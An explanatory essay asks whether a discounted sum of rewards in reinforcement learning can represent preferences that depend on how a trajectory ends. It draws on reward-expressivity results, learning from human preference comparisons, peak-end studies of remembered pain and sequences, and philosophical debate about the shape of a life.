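# Can a discounted sum of rewards represent preferences that depend on how a trajectory ends?

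## What does it mean for a discounted return to represent a preference?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns how to act from numerical feedback. It receives a number after each action, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns a larger total. This method rests on the assumption that we can capture what someone wants from a whole course of events by scoring each moment and adding up the scores. Yet people often judge a course of events by how it ends, as when a late betrayal spoils years of kindness. Whether a sum of scores can express such a judgement depends on what "express" means and what information each score can depend on.

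Some vocabulary first. A *state* describes the agent's surroundings at one moment, an *action* is what the agent does there, and a *transition* is a single step: a state, an action and the state that follows. A *trajectory* is a finite sequence of states and actions, with its early part as the beginning and its last part as the ending. A *reward* is the number that belongs to a step. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. The *discounted return* of a trajectory is then

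G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on.

With γ = 0.9, a three-step trajectory with rewards 2, 0 and 5 has a return of 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05. Reversing the rewards gives 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 6.62, because any γ below 1 gives earlier rewards more weight. A gain of 5 followed two steps later by a loss of 5 has a return of 5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0.95, so it still counts as mildly good overall.

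Discounting gives later rewards less weight, but this is a minor obstacle to representing preferences about endings, since a designer can always attach a very large reward to the last step. The more important restriction is that each reward enters the sum once, with a weight that depends only on its position, so later events cannot change how much an early reward contributes.

### A report and a disk

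For example, an agent first writes a report (A) or idles (B), then leaves the disk alone (X) or wipes it to free space (Y). Someone values the four possible trajectories as follows.

| | Leave the disk alone (X) | Wipe the disk (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the report (A) | 10 | 1 |
| Idle (B) | 0 | 1 |

The report is worth 10 if it survives, and the free space is worth 1. Comparing the two rows with the ending held fixed shows what writing the report contributes. Writing adds 10 if the agent leaves the disk alone, but nothing if the agent wipes it, because the report is gone and the person has the same free space whether or not it was written. The wipe *nullifies* the writing, meaning that it reduces the earlier event's contribution to zero.

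Whether wiping the disk is better than leaving it alone depends on what the agent did before. Wiping is better if the agent has idled (1 against 0), but much worse if it has written the report (1 against 10).

A later event can also *reverse* an earlier one, changing the sign of the earlier event's contribution. Suppose a friend promises to help you move house. If he turns up, the promise makes the outcome a little better than if he had come unannounced, because you could plan around him. If he stays away, the promise makes the outcome a good deal worse than if he had never made it.

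### Ranking trajectories, ranking lotteries, choosing policies

Suppose somebody proposes a reward function for the disk example. What would it take for its discounted return to represent the four values?

Under one definition, only the order of the returns matters. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) say that a reward function realises an ordering of trajectories when the returns fall in that same order. Here, AX would need the highest return, AY and BY equal returns, and BX the lowest. The 10 could therefore be 2 or 1,000.

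When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the returns matter as well as their order. An agent can rarely choose a trajectory directly. It chooses actions that lead to various trajectories with various probabilities, so its options are *lotteries* over trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if we know only that someone prefers x to y and y to z, we can't tell whether they would choose y for certain or a coin toss between x and z. In the disk example, a fair coin toss between AX and BX has an expected value of 5, so it is better than a certain AY, which has a value of 1. If we lower the value of AX to 1.5, the order of the four trajectories stays the same, but the coin toss now has an expected value of 0.75, so the certain AY is better.

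The classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern covers this case. It concerns preferences over lotteries that meet four conditions:

- the person can compare any two lotteries;
- the preferences do not run in a circle;
- for any three lotteries there is some mixture of the best and the worst that is exactly as good as the one in between;
- mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is better.

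Such preferences always amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit. To represent a preference over lotteries, the discounted return must therefore match the utility of every trajectory, up to a shift and a positive rescaling, which is a much stronger requirement than ranking the trajectories correctly. The theorem doesn't settle whether a discounted return can meet this requirement, because it assigns a utility to each trajectory without constraining how the utilities of different trajectories relate to each other.

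On the most lenient reading, a reward function might count as good enough if the *policies* (rules for choosing actions) that maximise its expected return are the ones the person considers best. This is easy to arrange in the disk example, with a reward of 1 for writing, 1 for leaving the disk alone, and 0 for anything else. AX then has the highest return, as it should. But if a crash keeps the agent from writing anything, these rewards will still lead it to leave the disk alone, when the person would rather have the space. Abel and colleagues raise a similar problem with a small grid world that contains a goal square and a fire. A task defined only as "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. For this reason they also consider orderings over all policies, and sets of acceptable policies in place of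 a single best one.

A reward function that represents the preference over lotteries also orders single trajectories correctly, since a guaranteed outcome is a lottery with one prize. The correct order is enough to find the best trajectory when outcomes are deterministic. When chance affects the outcome, it may not be enough even to find the best policy, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

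### What the reward may depend on

The second ambiguity, probably the more important one for preferences about endings, is what the reward can depend on. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current transition, while a *history-dependent reward* may depend on everything that has happened so far. Rewards with a limited memory fall between the two.

If rewards can depend on the full history, the disk example is easy to represent. Take γ = 1 for simplicity. Writing the report gives a reward of 10, and idling or leaving the disk alone gives 0. Wiping the disk gives −9 if the agent has written the report and +1 if it has not. The totals are 10, 0, 1 and 1, as in the table. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the general method: reward each step by the change in utility it brings about, r = u(history with the new step) − u(history so far). When these rewards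 are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole trajectory up to a constant.

Here, this construction only needs to remember one bit of the history, which is whether there was a report. *Reward machines*, which are reward functions with a small built-in memory, work similarly, and the memory lets them represent more preferences. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an environment in which an agent moves back and forth between two states with the same two actions available in each. A reward machine can rank the policies that take different actions in the two states above the policies that take the same action in both, but no Markov reward can.

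Whether a Markov reward fails on the disk example depends on how the designer defines the state. If the state records whether the disk holds a report, then wiping a disk with a report on it and wiping an empty disk are different transitions, and a Markov reward can give −9 for one and +1 for the other. If the state leaves the report out, the two wipes are the same transition and get the same reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider it reasonable to assume that the present state contains everything needed to compare possible futures. In the disk example, that assumption holds for the first description of the state but not the second, though the person's preference is the same in both cases.

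Markov rewards have practical advantages over rewards that depend on the whole history. Abel and colleagues note that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes a history-dependent reward very hard to learn. Bowling and colleagues add that computing such a reward may require a complete memory of the past, which no bounded agent has.

The fixed discount factor is another, separate restriction. In an example from *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Someone assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to the middle and 50 to the high one, along with utilities for several routes that jump down partway. These utilities don't look irrational. But if there is one state per path and a single γ, the utilities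 of the high path and the jumping routes imply that the low path is worse than the middle one, whatever the value of γ.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which has shaped much of the field's thinking, holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the hypothesis follows from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, by the telescoping recipe above. It is a substantial claim only when the reward must be Markov, and in that case it holds under a further condition that Bowling and colleagues identified. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) therefore recommends treating the hypothesis as dependent on these conditions, which designers accept whenever they write down a reward function.

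### Learning the reward from comparisons

So far we have taken the four values as given. In practice, people find it hard to put numbers on behaviour, so a common alternative is to ask them which of two examples they prefer and infer the rewards from their answers. This requires a *preference model*, an assumed rule relating a person's hidden valuation to their choices.

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If two options have scores S₁ and S₂, the probability that the person chooses option 1 is

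P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did much to popularise this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked contractors to compare pairs of *clips*, one- to two-second pieces of a trajectory, from Atari games and simulated robots. Each clip's score was its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it. They trained a neural network to predict those rewards so that the formula's probabilities fitted the contractors' choices, assuming that people answered at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward.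 The method worked with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Two details of Christiano and colleagues' set-up matter for endings. They left discounting out of the formula, although they considered including it reasonable too. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that people do not care when something happens in a clip. The reward they learned was also nearly Markov, because it depended on the current observation and action or, in the Atari games, on the last four observations. They mentioned that a recurrent network could take in the whole sequence.

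We can learn only the order of someone's preferences from perfectly consistent choices, but if their choices are noisy in the way the formula describes, we can also learn the size of the gaps between scores, because they err more often when the scores are close. Skalse and colleagues prove results of this kind, but warn that they depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Suppose a person in the disk example compares complete trajectories and chooses by the formula, with the values in the table as scores. They will choose AX over BX about 99.995% of the time, and split evenly between AY and BY. From these frequencies we can recover that writing was worth 10 when the disk survived and nothing when it did not. Whether a fitted reward can retain that information depends on what the reward takes as input.

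### Why an ending may sway a judgement

Real people don't have an explicit table of values. If someone rates a trajectory lower because of how it ended, there are at least three possible explanations, with quite different consequences for the discounted sum.

A preference about how a trajectory ends may reflect the rewards expected after it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return (the sum of rewards within the clip), because the scrape is the only penalty in either clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the second. But a viewer who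 does so may still be adding up rewards, including those that will arrive after the clip stops, so this kind of sensitivity to endings is compatible with a discounted sum.

The ending may instead change the worth of what came before, as the wipe does. The four values belong to complete trajectories, so they involve no forecast of what follows. This case is difficult for a discounted sum because the writing has no fixed contribution that could be entered at the first step and left unchanged. The case is also easy to misread because, as *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* notes, it is often unclear whether a person compares trajectories by what happened or by the quality of the decisions. Someone might give AY a low mark because wiping a disk with a fresh report on it was a stupid decision, without having judged what the writing was worth in the end.

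Finally, the ending may dominate memory. The *peak-end rule* is the psychological finding that people judge remembered experiences largely by their most intense and final moments. Someone who enjoyed nearly all of a holiday may rate it poorly if the last day was wretched. That day may just be what comes to mind when they are asked, even if it didn't make the earlier days less pleasant.

One can try to separate these explanations. If the judge sees complete trajectories and knows that nothing follows, the judge has nothing left to forecast. If the judge can also see a full record of events while judging, memory is much less likely to distort the judgement. If the ending still has an effect under both conditions, that effect is the best candidate for a real change in the value of what came before, provided that the judge is rating the outcome and not the agent's good sense.

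## Do people judge a sequence of events by how it ends?

Psychologists have asked people to judge an experience they have had, to rate someone else's experience from a written description, and to choose between future sequences of events. In all three kinds of study, people made some judgements that cannot come from adding up the value of each moment. The ending does not always explain these judgements, and memory can distort them only when people are looking back on their own experience.

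### Remembered pain

In the best-known experiment, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, one hand spent 60 seconds in water at 14 °C. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at 14 °C and then 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but less so for most of them. The experimenters then let the students, who expected a third trial, choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one.

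No discounted sum of negative rewards can produce that choice. Let d₀, d₁ and so on be the discomfort in each second, all of them positive numbers, so that the rewards are −d₀, −d₁ and so on. The short trial has the return

S = −(d₀ + γd₁ + … + γ⁵⁹d₅₉).

The long trial starts with the same 60 seconds, so its return is

L = S − (γ⁶⁰d₆₀ + … + γ⁸⁹d₈₉).

Everything in the last bracket is positive if γ is above 0, so L is lower than S. A smaller positive γ shrinks the gap but doesn't change its sign.

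The last 30 seconds were still unpleasant, as the argument requires. The students reported their discomfort throughout on a dial from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds of the long trial the average was 8.34, and it fell by 2.65 to about 5.7 as the water warmed.

The peak-end rule fits the choices much better. If the discomfort at 60 seconds was also the worst, the average of the worst and final discomfort is about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. The rule also fits the differences between students. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the warming, 17 chose the long trial. Among the other 11, who felt little or no improvement, 5 chose the long trial and 6 chose the short one.

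The students' disregard for the extra 30 seconds is an example of *duration neglect*, the finding that the length of an experience has little effect on how people rate it afterwards. On average the students judged correctly which trial was longer, but this had little to do with their choice. They chose the trial they remembered as less uncomfortable overall, and most of them remembered wrongly. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the preference for the longer trial depends on looking back at it.

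Duration neglect also appears in hospitals. In a study by Redelmeier and Kahneman that Kahneman and colleagues summarise, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They rated the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. Pain at the worst and final moments predicted both ratings well. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length made no significant difference to the ratings. The doctors and nurses, who had not seen the patients' ratings, showed the same pattern when they judged how much the patients had suffered. *All's Bad That Ends Bad* notes that clinicians can use this pattern to lower the pain that patients report after surgery.

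### How strong is the peak-end rule?

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from studies of remembered experience. The correlation between the peak-end score and people's overall ratings was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.66. This is a large effect for psychology and corresponds to about a third of the variation in ratings. The beginning of an experience, its least intense moment and its general trend all had weaker effects, and its duration had almost none.

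However, a plain average of all the moments did about as well as the peak-end score. The two are hard to tell apart in many experiences, because a day with an awful peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too. *Mental effort and discomfort* did find that the average, the peak and the end each contributed separately when people recalled a demanding mental task. The total of their moment-by-moment ratings predicted nothing.

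Judging a trajectory by its average reward is much closer to summing its rewards than judging it by its ending is. For trajectories of the same length, ranking by average reward gives the same order as ranking by undiscounted total. The rankings can differ only when the lengths do, as in the cold-water experiment. Adding 30 seconds of milder pain increases the total pain but lowers the average, so a student who averaged every moment, without giving the ending extra weight, could also have chosen the long trial.

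People do not always judge an experience by its peak and end. In three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97, Mah and Bernstein did not reproduce an earlier finding that people are less satisfied with a good gift followed by a lesser one than with the good gift alone. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews research in which the peak and the end predicted ratings soon after an experience, but lost much of their influence somewhere between three and seven weeks later. It also describes a study of whole days in three national samples, where the best predictor of ratings was people's average feeling weighted by how long each episode lasted, and participants largely ignored how the day ended.

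The peak-end rule describes memories of short, intense experiences fairly well, but it is a poor basis for assuming that people always give endings extra weight.

### Judging a written record

People can neglect duration even when they are judging someone else's experience rather than remembering their own. In work that Kahneman and colleagues also describe, Varey and Kahneman showed people a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given by someone else every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only added five minutes of discomfort.

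Here an average of all the moments explains the judgements less well. Adding the 4 lowers that average only from 5 to 4.75, but it lowers the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6. Across all the series, a combination of peak and end accounted for 94% of the variation in judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%. These judges could see the numbers, so forgetting can't fully explain the effect of endings.

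People also judge entire lives this way. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, asked people to rate the desirability of lives from short descriptions. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers call this the "James Dean effect", after the film star who died young. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable when moderately bad years were added to it.

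If the rewards for the added years are positive, a discounted sum must rank the longer wonderful life higher, by the same argument as for the cold water. But the lives being compared also differ in length, and adding mildly pleasant years to a wonderful life lowers its average quality, so people may be judging the average rather than the ending. The James Dean effect is therefore strong evidence against summing, but weaker evidence that the ending has a special role.

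How people judge a life can even depend on what happens after it ends. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* treats events after a person's death as much like traditional endings, in that they shift how people rate the life as a whole. Such events cannot add a pleasant or painful moment for the person who died. If they change the rating, they must do so by changing how the judge sees the life already lived. This is closer to wiping the disk than anything in the cold-water experiment is.

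### Choosing a sequence in advance

When people plan a sequence of events, they often save the best for last. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Most (86%) preferred the French dinner. Of those, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two when it was the only dinner on offer. But when they were offered both dinners, a month apart, 57% chose to have the Greek one first and the French one second.

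A weighted sum of rewards can represent the second choice on its own. Suppose the French dinner is worth 10 and the Greek one 4. French first has a value of 10 + 4γ, and Greek first has a value of 4 + 10γ, so Greek first has the higher value whenever γ is greater than 1. This violates the usual assumption that later rewards count for less, but we are still adding up separate dinners. A fixed set of weights can't explain why the same person would want the French dinner sooner on its own and later as part of a pair.

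A stronger test is whether people's choice between two beginnings depends on an ending that both options share. Loewenstein and Prelec describe such a test with 37 Yale students, who chose between A and B and then between C and D. The shares come from *Negative Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991).

| Option | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
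| A | Fancy French dinner | Home | Home | 16% |
| B | Home | Fancy French dinner | Home | 84% |
| C | Fancy French dinner | Home | Fancy lobster dinner | 54% |
| D | Home | Fancy French dinner | Fancy lobster dinner | 46% |

A large majority of the students preferred the later French dinner when both options ended with dinner at home. When both ended with lobster instead, a small majority preferred the earlier French dinner, so at least 14 of the 37 students must have switched.

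To see why this breaks additivity, give the three weekends any weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and write F, H and L for the values of French, home and lobster dinners. The difference between A and B is

(w₁F + w₂H + w₃H) − (w₁H + w₂F + w₃H) = (w₁ − w₂)(F − H).

The difference between C and D is

(w₁F + w₂H + w₃L) − (w₁H + w₂F + w₃L) = (w₁ − w₂)(F − H).

The two options in each question have the same last weekend, so it cancels, and anyone who adds up weighted dinners and prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. This holds for any weights, so letting γ exceed 1 doesn't change it. If choices include random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing B over A must still equal that of choosing D over C, because the gap between the two scores is the same in both questions.

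The dinner test is therefore more direct evidence against summing than a preference for improvement is. The sequences are also equally long, so averaging the dinners would not explain the result.

### Why the lobster dinner matters

A simple explanation would be that people don't want fancy dinners on consecutive weekends. A Markov reward might capture that, since a transition includes two neighbouring states and the reward could be lower when both contain fancy dinners. Loewenstein and Prelec therefore extended the plan to five weekends, with extra dinners at home between the fancy ones. Among 51 museum visitors, 88% still chose the later French dinner when the plan had no lobster dinner, but only about half did when it included one. The interaction now spans non-neighbouring weekends, so a Markov reward could represent it only if the state also recorded what the person had eaten earlier.

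Loewenstein and Prelec's own explanation is that people want good things to improve over time but also want them spread out. Their model compares the enjoyment someone has had so far with what they would have had if the total had been spread evenly. At weekend t the difference is

dₜ = (enjoyment so far under even spreading) − (actual enjoyment so far).

A positive dₜ means that the person has saved enjoyment for later. The value of the sequence is then

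V = total enjoyment + β × (sum of dₜ) + σ × (sum of |dₜ|).

A positive β represents a taste for improvement, and a negative σ represents a dislike of uneven spreading. Suppose eating at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2. With β = 0.2 and σ = −0.5, chosen for illustration, the four options have these values:

- A: 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.30
- B: 1 + 0 − 0.33 = 0.67
- C: 3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.70
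- D: 3 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 2.40

B ranks above A and C ranks above D, matching the students' majority choices. The middle weekend is a good place for the French dinner when it is the only fancy one, but when there is also a lobster dinner, having the French dinner early spreads the two treats more evenly.

The lobster dinner changes how much the earlier French dinner contributes and when it is best to have it, but it doesn't nullify the French dinner or make it worse in hindsight. The dinner test is therefore strong evidence that people's preferences can depend on combinations of events, but not particularly strong evidence that people judge a sequence by its ending.

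People seem to prefer a better ending mainly when events are close enough together to be seen as one sequence. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule a weekend with friends and one with an irritating aunt. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first, compared with 52% when the weekends were six months apart.

### Rising salaries and plain money

Salaries are a popular example of the preference for improvement. In Loewenstein and Sicherman's *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* (1991), 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The total is the same, but the falling salary pays more at the start, so a worker could save the difference, earn interest and end up with more to spend. Explaining this kind of advantage to respondents had little effect on their preferences.

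One problem is that a salary may suggest something about the future. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, suggest that people may extend a sequence in their heads even when told not to. Someone who sees 2, 3, 4 may imagine a 5 coming next, and someone who sees 4, 3, 2 may imagine a 1. If so, preferring the rising sequence is compatible with a discounted sum, because the person is counting imagined rewards that the experimenter left out. Knox and colleagues' example of the car has the same problem, because the crash comes just after the clip stops.

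Frederick and Loewenstein also found that the preference for improvement largely disappeared when they asked about sequences in other ways. They asked 181 Princeton students to compare two laboratories' offers for taking part in a study. One laboratory would pay $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year. The other would pay $1,000 now and a larger amount in a year, and the students stated how large that amount would have to be to make the offers equally good. Someone who prefers rising payments should accept less than $2,000, but only 4 students did. The average answer was $2,711, so the students wanted substantial compensation for the delay.

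The contrast also appeared with unpleasant tasks. When students chose between two orders of an electric shock, holding a hand in ice water and a boring counting task, 73% preferred to start with the shock and end with the counting. But other students did not ask for less money to do the tasks in that order. When people could distribute movies, massages or headaches over several years themselves, about half of their sequences were roughly flat. The rest were about equally likely to improve or decline, although the results varied by type of event.

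Frederick and Loewenstein think that choosing between sequences side by side draws attention to whether each one goes up or down, whereas pricing them makes people think about what they give up by waiting. The 83% figure therefore depends on how people were asked as well as on their preferences about salaries. Christiano and colleagues' contractors also compared clips side by side, so the effect of the method is relevant to learning rewards from human judgements.

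### Two explanations from reinforcement learning

Some researchers have tried to explain these findings with the machinery of reinforcement learning itself. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that people seek *prediction errors*, the amounts by which things turn out better than they expected. If V̂ is someone's estimate of the discounted reward still to come, the prediction error at one step is

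δ = reward + γV̂(next state) − V̂(current state).

On this view, people choose goals for which they expect a large discounted sum of these prediction errors. As someone approaches a goal, the errors roughly track how fast the estimated value is rising. Gershman argues that this is why people like rewards to increase over time. He also cites a gambling experiment in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people felt.

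This explanation has a difficulty that follows from Gershman's own algebra. If the estimates stay fixed, the intermediate V̂ terms cancel when we add up the errors, leaving the discounted return minus V̂(starting state). With γ = 0.9, the rising rewards 1, 2, 3 have a return of 5.23 and the falling rewards 3, 2, 1 have a return of 5.61. The falling sequence still has the higher total after we subtract the same starting estimate from both. To favour the rising one, the person must start the two sequences with different expectations or revise the estimates along the way. The proposal may still be right about why people enjoy improvement, but replacing rewards with prediction errors does not by itself produce a preference for it.

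In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) propose that the bias comes from learning. They treat the correct value of an experience as a discounted sum, which the learner estimates badly. They built a small environment with two ten-step paths. One gives a reward of 2 at every step. The other gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With γ = 0.95, the steady path is worth about 16.05 and the other about 12.81.

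Veselý and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate these values using *eligibility traces*, a method that spreads credit for a reward back over earlier states. A setting called λ controls how far back the credit goes. When λ was between roughly 0.15 and 0.50, the network's estimate was higher for the path with the large peak than for the steady one. They attribute this to the reward of 10, which causes an update large enough to distort the network's other estimates. The bias disappeared when they used RMSprop, a training method that scales down updates when recent ones have been large.

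Veselý and colleagues suggest that human peak-end effects may have a similar origin. A single toy environment is weak evidence for that, and the experiment shows little about endings in particular, because the inferior path had both a large peak and a substantial final reward. They did not move or remove the final reward to see what difference it made.

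## Is a preference for a good ending a mistake or a value?

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial seem to have made a mistake, because they put up with extra discomfort and gained only a milder memory. Someone who would rather repair a troubled marriage than replace it also cares about more than the sum of the good and bad days, but that preference is much less obviously a mistake.

Philosophers discuss this as a question about *well-being*, or how well a life goes for the person living it. Momentary well-being is how well off someone is at a particular time, and lifetime well-being is how good the whole life is for them. *Additivism* is the view that lifetime well-being is the sum of momentary well-being. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble describes this sum as the area under a curve of someone's well-being against their age, and names Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley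 as the leading defenders of additivism. In reinforcement learning terms, the sum is a return with γ = 1.

### Two lives and two marriages

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman asks the reader to compare two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a series of disasters to a miserable old age. Each moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, so the sums of momentary well-being are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the improving life better.

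Velleman argues that it is at least reasonable to prefer a life that improves over time, and his argument doesn't depend on that preference being right. If well-being were additive, the preference would be as plainly wrong as thinking that 3 + 5 is more than 5 + 3.

He adds that if well-being were additive, every good year would raise the lowest value a life could end up with, and every bad year would lower the highest. But someone who has read the first few chapters of a biography doesn't think the subject's childhood has already limited how well the life could turn out.

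Velleman's other main example compares two lives in which ten troubled years of marriage come before lasting happiness. In one, the person divorces, immediately remarries happily, and regards the first marriage as wasted time. In the other, the couple stay together and the troubled years become the foundation of a happy relationship. The person is equally well off from day to day in both lives, but Velleman thinks the second may well be better because the bad years contributed to the later happiness.

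A preference between the two marriages is harder for an additivist to explain than a preference for the rising life over the falling one, which could come from giving later years more weight. The two marriages contain the same momentary values in the same order, so any discount factor or other set of weights gives both the same total.

Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, and therefore what the earlier ones contribute to the life. He compares someone who learns from a misfortune with someone who suffers the same misfortune but learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. Learning from the misfortune cancels it, while learning from the encyclopedia compensates for it. The first case is nullification, as in the disk example, except that the later event removes a harm instead of a benefit.

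Velleman thinks success in adulthood may make up for an unhappy childhood, but doesn't make the childhood itself any happier. He concludes that people have an interest in being well off at each moment and a separate interest in having a good life, and that neither automatically overrides the other. He also accepts that a person may rationally be willing to die with a few good weeks or months still ahead if that would be a better end to their story, which is close to the James Dean effect.

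### An upward slope or a connection between events?

The rising life suggests that improvement is valuable in itself. The marriages suggest instead that value depends on how events are connected, such as whether an effort succeeded or someone repaired a harm. The second claim is easier to defend.

Velleman separates them with a thought experiment about a politician who knows nothing about his life and must choose whether to have ten successful years in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects the politician would be indifferent. But the politician would care if he learned that the early success would lead to a sudden decline, or that the late success would complete a long climb.

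In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) gives further cases in which slope doesn't seem to matter. In one weekend, a man has a great time watching football on Friday, feels terrible on Saturday after drinking too much, and recovers slightly on Sunday. In another, he starts the weekend hungover from Thursday and has the great time on Sunday. Dorsey doesn't think the second weekend is better. He also doesn't think it matters whether someone who spends a whole life attached to a pleasure machine gets steadily more pleasure or steadily less, if the total is the same.

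Dorsey's most realistic case compares two sporting careers. John Riggins had his greatest success as an American football player at 33, while Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies. Dorsey sees no reason to think that peaking much later made McKeon's life better. He concludes that an upward slope is usually a sign of something valuable, such as a long project that succeeded, and has no value of its own.

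The weekend example is less convincing than the others, because ordinary people do seem to care whether things get better or worse over short periods. Loewenstein and Prelec's museum visitors, for example, put the irritating aunt before the friends. But the visitors were planning ahead, and an additivist can count getting the dread over with and having something to look forward to as momentary benefits.

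Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, tries to say exactly which connections matter. He proposes that the value an event has as part of someone's story is

contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × how far the person deserves success.

Desert here depends on how much the person has used their own abilities, so a success counts for more if it is earned than if it comes by luck. The goals can include ones the person adopts only later. Suppose marriage counselling contributes 0.5 to a happy marriage worth 20, and the desert factor is 0.8. The value of the counselling is then 0.5 × 20 × 0.8 = 8. If the couple divorce anyway and the counselling doesn't help in the next marriage, its contribution and value are both 0. Kauppinen offers the formula as a rough guide for comparing options, and doesn't claim that anyone can measure these factors precisely.

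This approach has difficulty explaining why people also seem to prefer improvement that they did nothing to bring about. Kauppinen discusses Elizabeth Harman's example of two gay men, one who lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance and another who lives through the reverse. Neither man's actions affect what happens. Kauppinen agrees that the first life seems preferable, and suggests that a person's story may be closely connected to the story of a group they identify with. He calls this speculative, and it looks like an attempt to make the case fit the theory. It may be simpler to accept that improvement sometimes has a little value of its own.

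### Hidden differences and bias

An additivist can reply that people don't actually imagine lives with equal sums. As Kauppinen reports, Feldman suggests that we tacitly give the rising life some extra pleasure, because the person living it can enjoy watching things improve. The rising life would then be better, but only because its sum is higher. Feldman also suggests that we may be responding to the beauty of the story and mistaking that beauty for a benefit to the person living it.

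Frederick and Loewenstein suspect that people imagine more than they are told. If so, people who are told to assume that two lives contain equal total well-being may not manage to do so. Velleman replies that people would explain their preference for the rising life by saying that it gets better, and wouldn't claim that the joys of retirement are greater than those of childhood. But people often don't know what influenced their judgement, so their explanations aren't strong evidence.

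In the marriage example, an additivist might object that the person wanted the first marriage to work and got that wish in only one of the lives. Velleman therefore adds an equally strong wish to start again with someone else, which the person never acts on during the troubled years. Each ending then fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, but Velleman still prefers the life in which the couple's efforts pay off. The difference between the lives is therefore less likely to come from counting satisfied desires, although this argument relies on the reader sharing his reaction.

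Others think the preference is partly a bias. Hersch and Weltman (2022) argue in *A new well-being atomism* that people overvalue stories with good endings and give too little credit to what came before. On Kauppinen's view, if an athlete trains hard and then loses the championship through bad luck, her training turns out to have been bad for her. Hersch and Weltman think it was good for her to the extent that she could expect it to help. They compare it to an investment, which we price by its expected return, and note that it would be unreasonable to fire a banker whose good investments failed through bad luck.

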